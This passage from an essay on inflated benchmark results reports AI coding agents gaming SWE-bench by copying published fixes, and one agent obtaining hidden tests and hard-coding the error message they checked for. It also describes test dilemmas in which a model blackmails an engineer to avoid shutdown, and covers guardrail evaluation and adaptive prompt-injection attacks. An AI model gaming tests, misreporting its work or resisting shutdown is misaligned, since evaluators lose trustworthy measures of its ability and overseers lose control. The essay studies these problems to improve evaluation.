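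The gain was only a few per cent, far less than the hundredfold speed-ups from parallel computing, but it was enough to reverse a ranking on the affected program. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two 60-core Intel chips from successive generations. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. Going by these scores, a buyer who mainly cared about that kind of work would have chosen the wrong chip.

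### Why SPEC kept the marked results

SPEC states in its notice that the results remain "for historical reference". There are good reasons to keep them. The machines ran the programs in the published times, and nine of the ten scores are unaffected. Because SPEC requires the individual scores to be reported, readers can exclude xalancbmk from both sides of a comparison. Deleting the records would also have removed the evidence used in the check above.

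The overall score, however, remains uncorrected, and someone who copies it into a spreadsheet may never see the compiler notes further down the page. The notice also came late, since the marked Gold 6326 result appeared in April 2023 and the version with the notice dates from the end of January 2024, after Intel had released a compiler without the optimisation.

Tom's Hardware described the optimisation as essentially cheating. SPEC didn't call it that in its notice, or explain what the compiler did to the program. A commenter at ServeTheHome suggested that compilers naturally become tuned to the benchmarks because developers run the same test programs before every release. That surely happens, but it fits poorly with SPEC's finding that the optimisation relied on knowledge of the benchmark's data as well as its code.

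A benchmark program is a sample whose running time people use to predict the running time of similar programs. The prediction works only if whatever speeds up the sample also speeds up the others. Another commenter, at Tom's Hardware, argued that if xalancbmk represents real work, speeding it up helps real users, and if it doesn't, the benchmark was useless anyway. But even if xalancbmk is realistic, an optimisation that works on it alone makes the prediction unreliable.

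### Coding agents that find the published fix

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software projects. An agent receives the project as it was before the fix, but the fix is usually still on the web. In 2026 Cursor, which sells its own coding agent, examined how often agents looked it up. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

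Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt had passed. By its count, 63% of the successful attempts retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the version history included with the project, which still contained the fix.

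One agent found a web page that exposed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they checked for.

Cursor then reran the models in a stricter harness that replaced the version history with a single starting entry and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. Cursor did the same on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark.

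| Benchmark and model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

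Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, but most of those successes didn't depend on the lookup. Its score of 87.1% corresponds to about 637 solved tasks, and 63% of those is about 401. Under the strict harness, the model's score fell by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. Even if all 103 were among the 401, the model still solved about 300 of them without access to the fix, so it often copied an answer that it could have worked out.

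The effect on apparent progress is larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the improvement disappeared. Copying may also explain how models passed some of the tasks that OpenAI judged to be broken, since a copied fix meets requirements that the instructions leave out.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with the developers of the other models, and Jain recommends benchmarks based on private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and among the 18 model settings that Jain lists for Multilingual, it fell from ninth place to last. Jain doesn't give an error rate for the AI auditor, so the 63% is uncertain. The drops in score don't depend on the auditor, and the two on SWE-bench Pro are far larger than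 the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on a similar benchmark.

The exact figures apply only to Cursor's setup. Agents looked for the fix more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Cursor also used copies of SWE-bench from before its maintainers removed later changes from the version history.

### Retrieval during the test and memory from training

A model can also reproduce a fix that was in its training data. Blocking the internet doesn't prevent this, and the record of the attempt may show no sign of it. Evaluators usually address this by using problems newer than the training data, such as those from the 2025 mathematics contest on which Qwen's gains from random rewards mostly disappeared.

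A model can retrieve answers during the test even if its developer kept the whole benchmark out of the training data. Retrieval leaves evidence, such as a command that fetches the accepted change from GitHub, and evaluators can prevent it by changing the harness. A model can also retrieve some fixes and remember others. The 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored in the strict harness may include remembered fixes, so it too may overstate the model's ability to solve problems.

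The test setup can prompt an agent to search for an existing solution. In a Multilingual task about a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the test machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### Whether a good engineer would do the same

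An engineer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix, because writing a new one wastes time and may introduce mistakes. On this view, the standard harness is realistic, while the strict harness tests agents under conditions that no programmer works in.

Broad access is appropriate for testing some claims. A company that runs an old version of a public program may want an agent to find a fix in a newer version and adapt it. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of the task when the aim is to test how well an agent uses its surroundings. The strict harness also blocks online documentation, which engineers often consult, so some of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point drop may come from losing legitimate help.

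But people mostly use these scores to predict how well an agent will handle their own bugs, whose fixes haven't been published and aren't in the project's version history. For a company with new bugs in private code, the strict score is the better guide, though it is probably a little low because the agent would have documentation. A good engineer who copied a fix would also tell colleagues where it came from, and wouldn't hardcode an error message just to satisfy a test.

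Evaluators can avoid most of the dispute by publishing and labelling both scores. In a hacking test, a working attack that the agent finds online raises much the same problem as one built into the harness.

### Keeping the best of many private variants

A developer can raise a published score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, without changing any of them or finding any test answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

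The researchers sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models that appeared under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

Suppose a developer enters *N* variants that are equally good. Their scores will still differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by

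*σ* × ∫ *x* · *N* · *φ*(*x*) · *Φ*(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

where *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution and *Φ*(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The term *Φ*(*x*)^(*N*−1) is the chance that all the other variants score lower. For ten variants the integral is 1.54, so the best one is expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, although none is better than the others.

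Singh and colleagues tested the smallest case by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies the standard deviation of about 11 points used in the table.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best, standard deviations | In points, if *σ* is 11 |
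|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Georges and colleagues found the same error when researchers reported the best of thirty Java runs. It is harder to notice here because outsiders don't know how many runs there were.

### The ranking operator's reply

Arena, which runs the ranking, disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It correctly objected that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. With intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But noise is enough for the paper's argument, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

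Arena's objection to the paper's simulation was stronger. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. Singh and colleagues write in one place that ten variants would raise the best score by about 100 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. In another, they write that twenty would raise it by about 50, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

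Arena also argued that the bias quickly disappears as new visitors vote. New votes dilute it, but how quickly depends on how many old votes the score still includes. If 3,000 votes produced an 11-point excess and Arena adds 2,000 unbiased ones, roughly three fifths of the excess, or 6 to 7 points, remains. Excluding votes cast before the selection would remove the bias at once. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned instead to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

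Arena also said in its defence that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this reply because it didn't address the paper's point. If a developer releases a variant because it scored highest, the published score is still the highest of the variants' scores.

Variants usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one then brings a real gain that fresh votes won't remove. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Arena thinks it is good if its ranking helps developers find the model people prefer. That is reasonable for voters' preferences, but a variant chosen because it pleases voters may be no better at other work. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the ranking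 raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how such training would affect the ranking itself.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test many variants. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking. Arena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test many variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Equal access wouldn't remove the bias, because a developer that enters 27 variants gains more from luck than one that enters two. Singh and colleagues propose setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanently publishing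 every score.

### Which evidence identifies each cause

Investigators can't tell from an inflated score alone how it came about, so they have to examine the compiler's output or the model's training data, where deliberate tuning leaves traces. A narrow gain, such as a jump on the xalancbmk benchmark alone, is a reason to investigate. They can then change the test slightly, without making it harder, to see whether the gain carries over. The same check works when a developer gives a model safety training on cases like those in the test. The check measures how narrow the gain is, but only records of what the developers knew and intended can show that they tuned for the benchmark on purpose.

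When an agent finds a test's answers itself, the best evidence is a record of what it did, which shows how it found them, together with a second run in which it can't reach them, which shows how much they raised its score. This evidence doesn't imply that the developer wanted the behaviour. Cursor, for example, reported that its own model had done this.

Selective publication cannot be detected from the published model or its transcripts, because every vote is real and the chosen variant did get the score. Detecting it requires knowing the number of unpublished attempts, which Singh and colleagues could estimate only by collecting contests and identifying the disguised models. A fresh test of the chosen variant shows how much of its lead was luck.

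The causes can also reinforce each other. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten variants on an open coding benchmark will tend to pick one that is good at finding published fixes, even if nobody checks how it got its score. Rerunning the benchmark wouldn't expose this, because the variant would find the fixes again.

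## Safety measures credited with more protection than they provide

A mitigation can get a good score without anyone fitting it to the test, because the model behind it may already refuse most harmful requests. Its benefit is the harm rate without it minus the harm rate with it, on the same model and the same requests:

benefit = *h*₀ − *h*₁

Here the harm rate is the attack success rate, *h*₀ for the model alone and *h*₁ with the mitigation in place.

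### Why counting refusals misleads

Suppose a guardrail, which screens requests or answers separately from the model, blocks 98 of 100 harmful requests. If the model alone would have refused 95 of the 100, the guardrail could add protection against only the other 5. It missed 2 requests, so it blocked between 3 and 5 of those 5. Crediting it with all 98 blocks overstates its contribution by a factor of about 20 to 33.

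If a guardrail blocks *B* of *N* requests and the model alone would answer *H* of the *N* harmfully, the guardrail prevents between max(0, *B* + *H* − *N*) and min(*B*, *H*) harmful answers. For 100 requests, with 98 blocks and 5 harmful answers, the range is 3 to 5. With 28 blocks and 57 harmful answers, it is 0 to 28, so the number of blocks alone can't show whether the guardrail prevented any harm.

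Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put the guardrail WildGuard in front of two freely available models and sent each the same 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refused by the model alone | Blocked by the guardrail | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 96 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 14 | 100 | 45 | 0 |

(The first row includes 96 refusals and 5 harmful answers because separate AI judges look for each, and both can count the same response.)

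The guardrail did the same thing in both rows, but its benefit was 5 percentage points on one model and 45 on the other. Even on Pixtral, 100 blocks prevented only 45 harmful answers. At least 41 of Pixtral's own responses were neither refusals nor harmful; for instance, some were evasive or useless.

### One guardrail with 0%, 45% or 99% of the refusals

Zhang and colleagues then asked how many of a protected system's refusals come from the guardrail. They found that the number depends on the text evaluators give the guardrail.

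| What the guardrail read | Blocks by the guardrail, of 100 | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | all of them | 0% |
| The request as sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The benchmark's own plain version of the request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A guardrail in real use can encounter the conditions in the top two rows but not the one in the bottom row, because the plain version exists only in the benchmark's files. A typical results table would describe all three conditions identically.

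Counting WildGuard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals takes almost no extra work, because evaluators can use responses they have already saved. When WildGuard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the model, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. The researchers counted the responses that matched the fixed message exactly, then had an AI judge count refusals among the rest. A search for similar wording, rather than an exact match, would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

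The method works only for guardrails that block requests outright. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it also apportions only the refusals, not the harm prevented. In the bottom row, the model refused only about one request because the guardrail had blocked the others before the model could respond, not because the model had become less safe. Evaluators have to run the model without the guardrail to find out how it would have responded, which the researchers also did. They used the 100 requests in two different wordings.

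| Model and wording | Harm rate, no guardrail | Guardrail read the request as sent | Guardrail read the benchmark's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, wording A | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B, wording B | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, wording A | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, wording B | 51% | 31% | 1% |

The guardrail reduced the harm rate by 9 to 20 points when it read the input a real guardrail would read, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the benchmark's version of that input. In the top row, it blocked 28 requests, but the harm rate fell by only 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

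A system's total refusals can make its guardrail look more protective than it is, because the underlying model also refuses some requests by itself. On InternVL3-8B, a system whose guardrail could not read the requests refused 91 of 100, and a system whose guardrail could read them refused all 100. A buyer comparing those totals might think the two guardrails were almost equally good. On Pixtral, which refuses much less by itself, the harm rate was 59% with the guardrail that could not read the requests and 2% with the one that could.

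### How test code gives a defence too much to read

Even a careful evaluator can make this mistake. Some defences use the request at several steps, and the published code for one of them, ECSO, fills every step from a single field called the prompt. This works when the request sent matches the benchmark's version. When the two differ, the single field can't hold both, so a researcher who copies the code faithfully may give the defence the benchmark's version without noticing.

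ECSO has the model check its own answer and write a safer one if the check finds harm. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the harm rate was 68% without ECSO and 5% with it, an apparent benefit of 63 points. In a second test, where ECSO read the request as sent, the benefit was 3 points and not significant. The two tests ran on different days, and hosted models can change in between. When both tests were repeated together, the benefit with the request as sent was 11 points, still not significant, and the gap between the two benefits remained large.

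Zhang and colleagues predicted that the harm check would explain the gap, since a check that sees the plain request should detect more. To test this, they gave the benchmark's version of the request to one step at a time, on InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Giving it to the harm check made no significant difference, so ECSO had not become better at detecting harm. Giving it to the step that writes the replacement answer lowered the harm rate by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other with wording A, but had no clear effect with wording B. In that step, the model was answering the benchmark's version instead of the request under test.

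Another defence, SemanticSmooth, has the model answer several paraphrases of the request and chooses among the answers by vote. With wording A on InternVL3-8B, it cut the harm rate from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version its vote used. The extra information made little difference because the paraphrases always came from the request as sent.

No one knows how common the error is. The researchers found that one widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. Of the four other harnesses they examined, one stored the plain version but never used it, one tested a defence that reads only the model's answers, and one kept the two versions apart and documented the difference. They measured a gap in their own tests but found no published result that the error had inflated, and they describe it as a hazard in how harnesses are built. Their abstract reports "the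 same structural gap" in the other harnesses, which makes the problem sound more uniform than their findings show.

### A fixed set of attacks as an untuned competitor

A mitigation can also look too strong when the attacks used to test it don't adapt to it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the highest attack success rate against each defence was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the attacks were adapted to that defence. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adapted ones on a subset of 40 known to be vulnerable. The researchers were also introducing their own defence, which gave them a reason to show that existing ones fail.

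In a safety test, the attacks play the role that the untuned rival program plays in a systems benchmark. The developer may have spent months improving the defence, often with access to the published attacks, while nobody has adapted the attacks to the defence. A low attack success rate can then partly reflect weak attacks, just as the hundredfold speed-ups partly reflected untuned rival programs.

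Just as tuning Linux could only raise its score, more effort by attackers can only raise their success rate. A fixed test therefore gives a minimum for what attackers can achieve and a maximum for the protection the safety measure provides.

The comparison with servers is imperfect because anyone who buys a server can have it tuned, but many people who misuse a model will only copy attacks they find online. A fixed set of published attacks is a reasonable test of protection against these people if it is up to date. Evaluators who claim that a safety measure protects against a skilled and patient attacker need to put in comparable effort, as they do when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

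### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers have to report refusals of harmless requests alongside the protection a safety measure provides, just as systems researchers have to report how much a security defence slows a system down. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

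Zhang and colleagues tested three guardrails on 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous, and 100 ordinary harmless requests.

| Guardrail | Harmful, blocked | Harmless but dangerous-looking, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3 ranks last when scored only on harmful requests, but it is much better at distinguishing harmful requests from those that only look dangerous. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. At these rates, WildGuard would block all 10 harmful requests and about 1,300 harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 would block 8 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. The better choice depends on how much damage the two extra harmful answers could do, which differs between a service where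 users ask for medical advice and one where they ask about nerve agents.

Measuring a mitigation's drawbacks requires a baseline, just as measuring its benefits does. Zhang and colleagues also tested SAGE, a prompt that tells the model to check each request for harm before answering. It had some of the lowest harm rates in their comparison, but with SAGE, three Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests paired with an unrelated image. Without SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 21% of the same requests, so SAGE added 53 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash already refused 79%, and SAGE added only 14 points. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusals of harmless requests fell from 63% to 23% with SAGE.

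An evaluator who counts only what a safeguard blocks can completely miss the harmless requests it causes the model to refuse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a safety prompt that blocked nothing harmful but raised the model's own refusal rate on harmless requests from 8% to 39%.

Guardrails can also stop an agent from finishing safe tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that carry out physical tasks, reports that an unprotected agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. The rate fell to 45.15% with one guardrail that reads the agent's text plans, and to 59.20% with the guardrail that lowered it least. Nearly all the guardrails slowed the agent down, but one reduced its time by 9%. That guardrail also raised a false alarm on 18.39% of safe tasks, so some of the time saved may be work the agent never did.

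Developers sometimes loosen a safeguard because it blocks too many harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure covers all biology blocks, so it doesn't show how many of the earlier ones were mistakes.

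Even a metric that seems to include false alarms may give them too little weight. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model labels 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that get this label). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, *π*. Its score is therefore

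F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 without reading any of them, higher than five of the 21 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly recognised 97% of the safe records, scored only 0.702. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

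### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer may also credit safety work with an improvement that came from a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this across many safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The score is the first principal component of the results, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability score.

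| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Social bias | 77% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −50% |
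| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

On every test, a higher score means safer behaviour. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than capability benchmarks typically do with one another. A negative correlation means that more capable models behaved less safely. The researchers found it hard to predict which tests would correlate with capability, and they recommended that developers report this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

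A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability caused the higher safety scores, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. If capability did cause the improvement, it can still be real, since a model that knows more may mislead its users less, but a mitigation shouldn't get credit for it. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by running the same model with and without the mitigation instead of comparing this year's model with last year's, so that the model's knowledge and reasoning start out the same in both runs.

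Later studies confirm parts of this finding, but the pattern depends heavily on the test. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym and the model has to say which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because it is biased or because it reasons badly. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

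In contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their general quality as rated by users. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between capability and safety depended on how they scored R-Judge. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models, so correlations based on a few models deserve little trust.

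Low capability can make a model look safe too. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores them by how much they complete, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. A better harness could lower such an agent's safety score without changing its willingness to do harm, much as better elicitation raises a score on a hacking test.

### Training on cases like the test

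Comparing the same model before and after safety training still doesn't show that the benefit extends beyond the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests built on fictional dilemmas. In each test, a model working as an agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

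The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well. Training on about 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. By the subtraction at the start of this section, the training has a real benefit of 21 points for dilemmas of this kind.

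However, the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The result resembles the compiler optimisation that sped up one SPEC program and little else, although here the developers found the problem through their own check.

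A very different set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, produced the same improvement on the dilemmas. In these examples a user faces an ethical problem and asks the model for advice, so the model has no chance to misbehave as an agent. A model trained on them also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment.

The two sets of examples differed in how they were produced as well as in how closely they resembled the test, so the result doesn't by itself show that training works better when it looks less like the test. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the answers may therefore explain much of the difference. Separating the two causes would require applying the same rewriting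 to the dilemmas and comparing the results on the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known way of getting past a model's safeguards. If the claim is only that the model now resists that method, similar cases are the right test. But the dilemmas were meant to reveal a broader failure, so suppressing the behaviour in them could remove the symptom without fixing the failure.

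### What simple tests can support

Fixed tests are cheaper to run than adapted ones. He et al. used only 40 cases for their adapted tests because running every adapted attack on all 420 would have been too expensive. A developer can run a fixed test after every change to a model or filter, and other groups can repeat it exactly.

Fixed tests are good at finding regressions, changes that break something that used to work. If a new version of a filter fails on 12 cases that the old version handled, the developer knows which cases to examine. An adapted test is less suited to this because the attacks differ between versions, so a higher attack success rate could come from a weaker filter or a luckier search for attacks.

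Results on a fixed test can also change when the evaluators change nothing. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of their tests on different days with the same settings, some of them on models hosted by other companies. The attack success rates differed by up to 10 points, with a median difference of 2. A developer therefore can't conclude much from a 2-point change in a single run after updating a filter, but a 20-point change would be hard to explain by this variation.

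Failing a simple test is strong evidence that a safety measure has a weakness, since a measure that can't stop published attacks won't stop better ones. Passing is evidence only that the measure reduced harm on the tested cases, by the measured amount, for the tested model. That can be enough to choose between two filters for the same product, if the test also includes harmless requests and neither developer has trained on the cases.

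## Reporting rules that would expose these errors

Readers can catch most of these errors only if the evaluator publishes the right details, such as the attack success rate without the filter or the number of variants tried. Companies that sell processors and databases have long had to publish such details when they use an official benchmark, but AI evaluators mostly have voluntary checklists.

### How three industry bodies make companies disclose

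Anyone who publicises a SPEC CPU result has to disclose enough for other people to reproduce it. The rules for the 2026 edition require the test date, the hardware, the software versions, every setting that differs from the default, an explanation of each compiler option, and any environment variables that affect speed. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that changing only the size of the environment variables changed their results. If a tester learns later that some detail mattered, the published result has to be updated.

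SPEC requires testers to document changes that affect speed, even ones that have been forgotten. It gives the invented example of a company whose installation script makes 278 undocumented changes, 34 of which nobody remembers. Four of those 34 affect speed, so the tester would have to find and document them. The tester instead gives up on the script and starts from a clean installation.

SPEC requires testers to run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run. This prevents them from picking the best of thirty runs, though the rule alone wouldn't stop them from repeating the whole procedure and keeping the best result. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. It relies partly on their competitors to check scores, since AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia all belong to the committee behind the benchmark, according to SPEC (2026).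 If a company publicises a score, any SPEC member can ask for the raw file, which is due within ten working days. In SPEC's example, the file shows that Company A needed 50 chips to score 1,000, and Company B can point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25.

Database companies face stricter rules from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). For its main benchmarks, TPC (2024) requires a "full disclosure report" with source code, configuration files, price quotes and an auditor's letter, so that another member could recreate the result. According to TPC's *Submission Checklist*, a board of TPC members can replace the auditor only for the simpler "express" benchmarks.

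TPC certifies the auditors, normally after they score at least 85% on an exam and complete an apprenticeship. The company being audited chooses one from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. This creates a conflict of interest, which TPC limits by keeping the power to revoke an auditor's certificate and by giving other members 60 days to challenge each result. It also warns that "the audit does not guarantee compliance".

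Two of TPC's other rules help against untuned comparators:

- A company that tests another vendor's product without permission has to wait through a 60-day internal review before it can publicise the score as an official result. A similar delay in 1999 would have given Linux developers time to object before Mindcraft published its comparison.
- Companies may copy the tuning that rivals describe in their disclosure reports, as long as they use it only for TPC benchmarks. Someone who wants to run a rival's database properly can start from the rival's own settings.

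MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast machines train and run AI models. MLCommons, which runs it, has competitors review the results before publication. Under its 2024 rules, entrants submit their code, scripts and logs about a month ahead, and the other entrants have a week to file objections. If discussion doesn't resolve an objection, the entrants vote, and they may vote on their own entries. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" and doesn't try to avoid conflicts of interest. The committee can waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2%.

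MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies that skip the review to print "unverified" next to every score. A company that breaks the publicity rules has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also ban the company from future rounds or, if it keeps breaking the rules, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

Review by competitors, as in MLPerf's committee, suits claims that a product is fast, because rivals lose sales if an inflated result goes unchallenged. They gain much less by proving that another developer's model is better at hacking than reported, and they might invite the same scrutiny of their own. Trained auditors like TPC's are therefore better suited to tests of dangerous capabilities. However, they would need to give extra attention to surprisingly low scores in a hacking test, whereas TPC's auditors consider a more thorough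 audit when a result is far above earlier ones.

TPC's deadline for challenges also suits AI evaluations poorly. After the review period, members can no longer raise new technical objections, except for fraud or serious violations, on the grounds that results soon stop mattering commercially. But a claim that a model is safe matters for as long as people use the model.

### Base and peak scores for AI models

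SPEC allows testers to tune the compiler separately for each program, but the result counts as a "peak" score. For the "base" score, all programs in the same language need the same compiler options in the same order. Base is meant for users who care about speed but won't spend time tuning every program. Nobody can publish a peak score on SPEC's website without the base score next to it.

AI evaluators could publish a similar pair of scores. The standard-setup score would come from a public harness with the same prompt and resource budget for every task. The best-elicitation score would come from whichever setup worked best, described in full. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF.

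For peak results, SPEC also lets testers guide the compiler with a trial run of the program, but the run must use training data that SPEC supplies, not the test data. Evaluators follow the same principle when they improve a harness on practice tasks and keep the test tasks for the end.

Other parts of the scheme would need changing. SPEC's base options are uniform within one company's result, but each company chooses its own compiler and options. *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) objects that this freedom doesn't produce equivalent setups for comparing processors, but also that a single fixed setup can hide differences in how processors behave. Both problems apply to AI. A standard-setup score needs a shared harness, but one harness may suit some models better than others, as METR's preliminary results suggested for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so two or three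 standard harnesses would be safer than one.

SPEC also makes peak scores optional and lets a tester who has run only base report the result as a peak score, because every valid base result also satisfies the peak rules. This is harmless for processors because a company that skips the tuning only makes its own machine look slower. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same rule would let a developer skip elicitation and present a low standard score as the best anyone could get. Reporting rules for these tests must therefore make the best-elicitation score compulsory.

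For a mitigation, the tuning that matters is that of the attacks. A report should therefore give two scores, a standard one from a fixed set of published attacks and a second from attacks adapted to the mitigation. Each score needs its own baseline, measured with the same attacks but without the mitigation.

### Four proposals for AI evaluations

None of the four main proposals for AI gives anyone SPEC's power to refuse or mark a result.

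| Proposal | Intended users | What it covers | Status |
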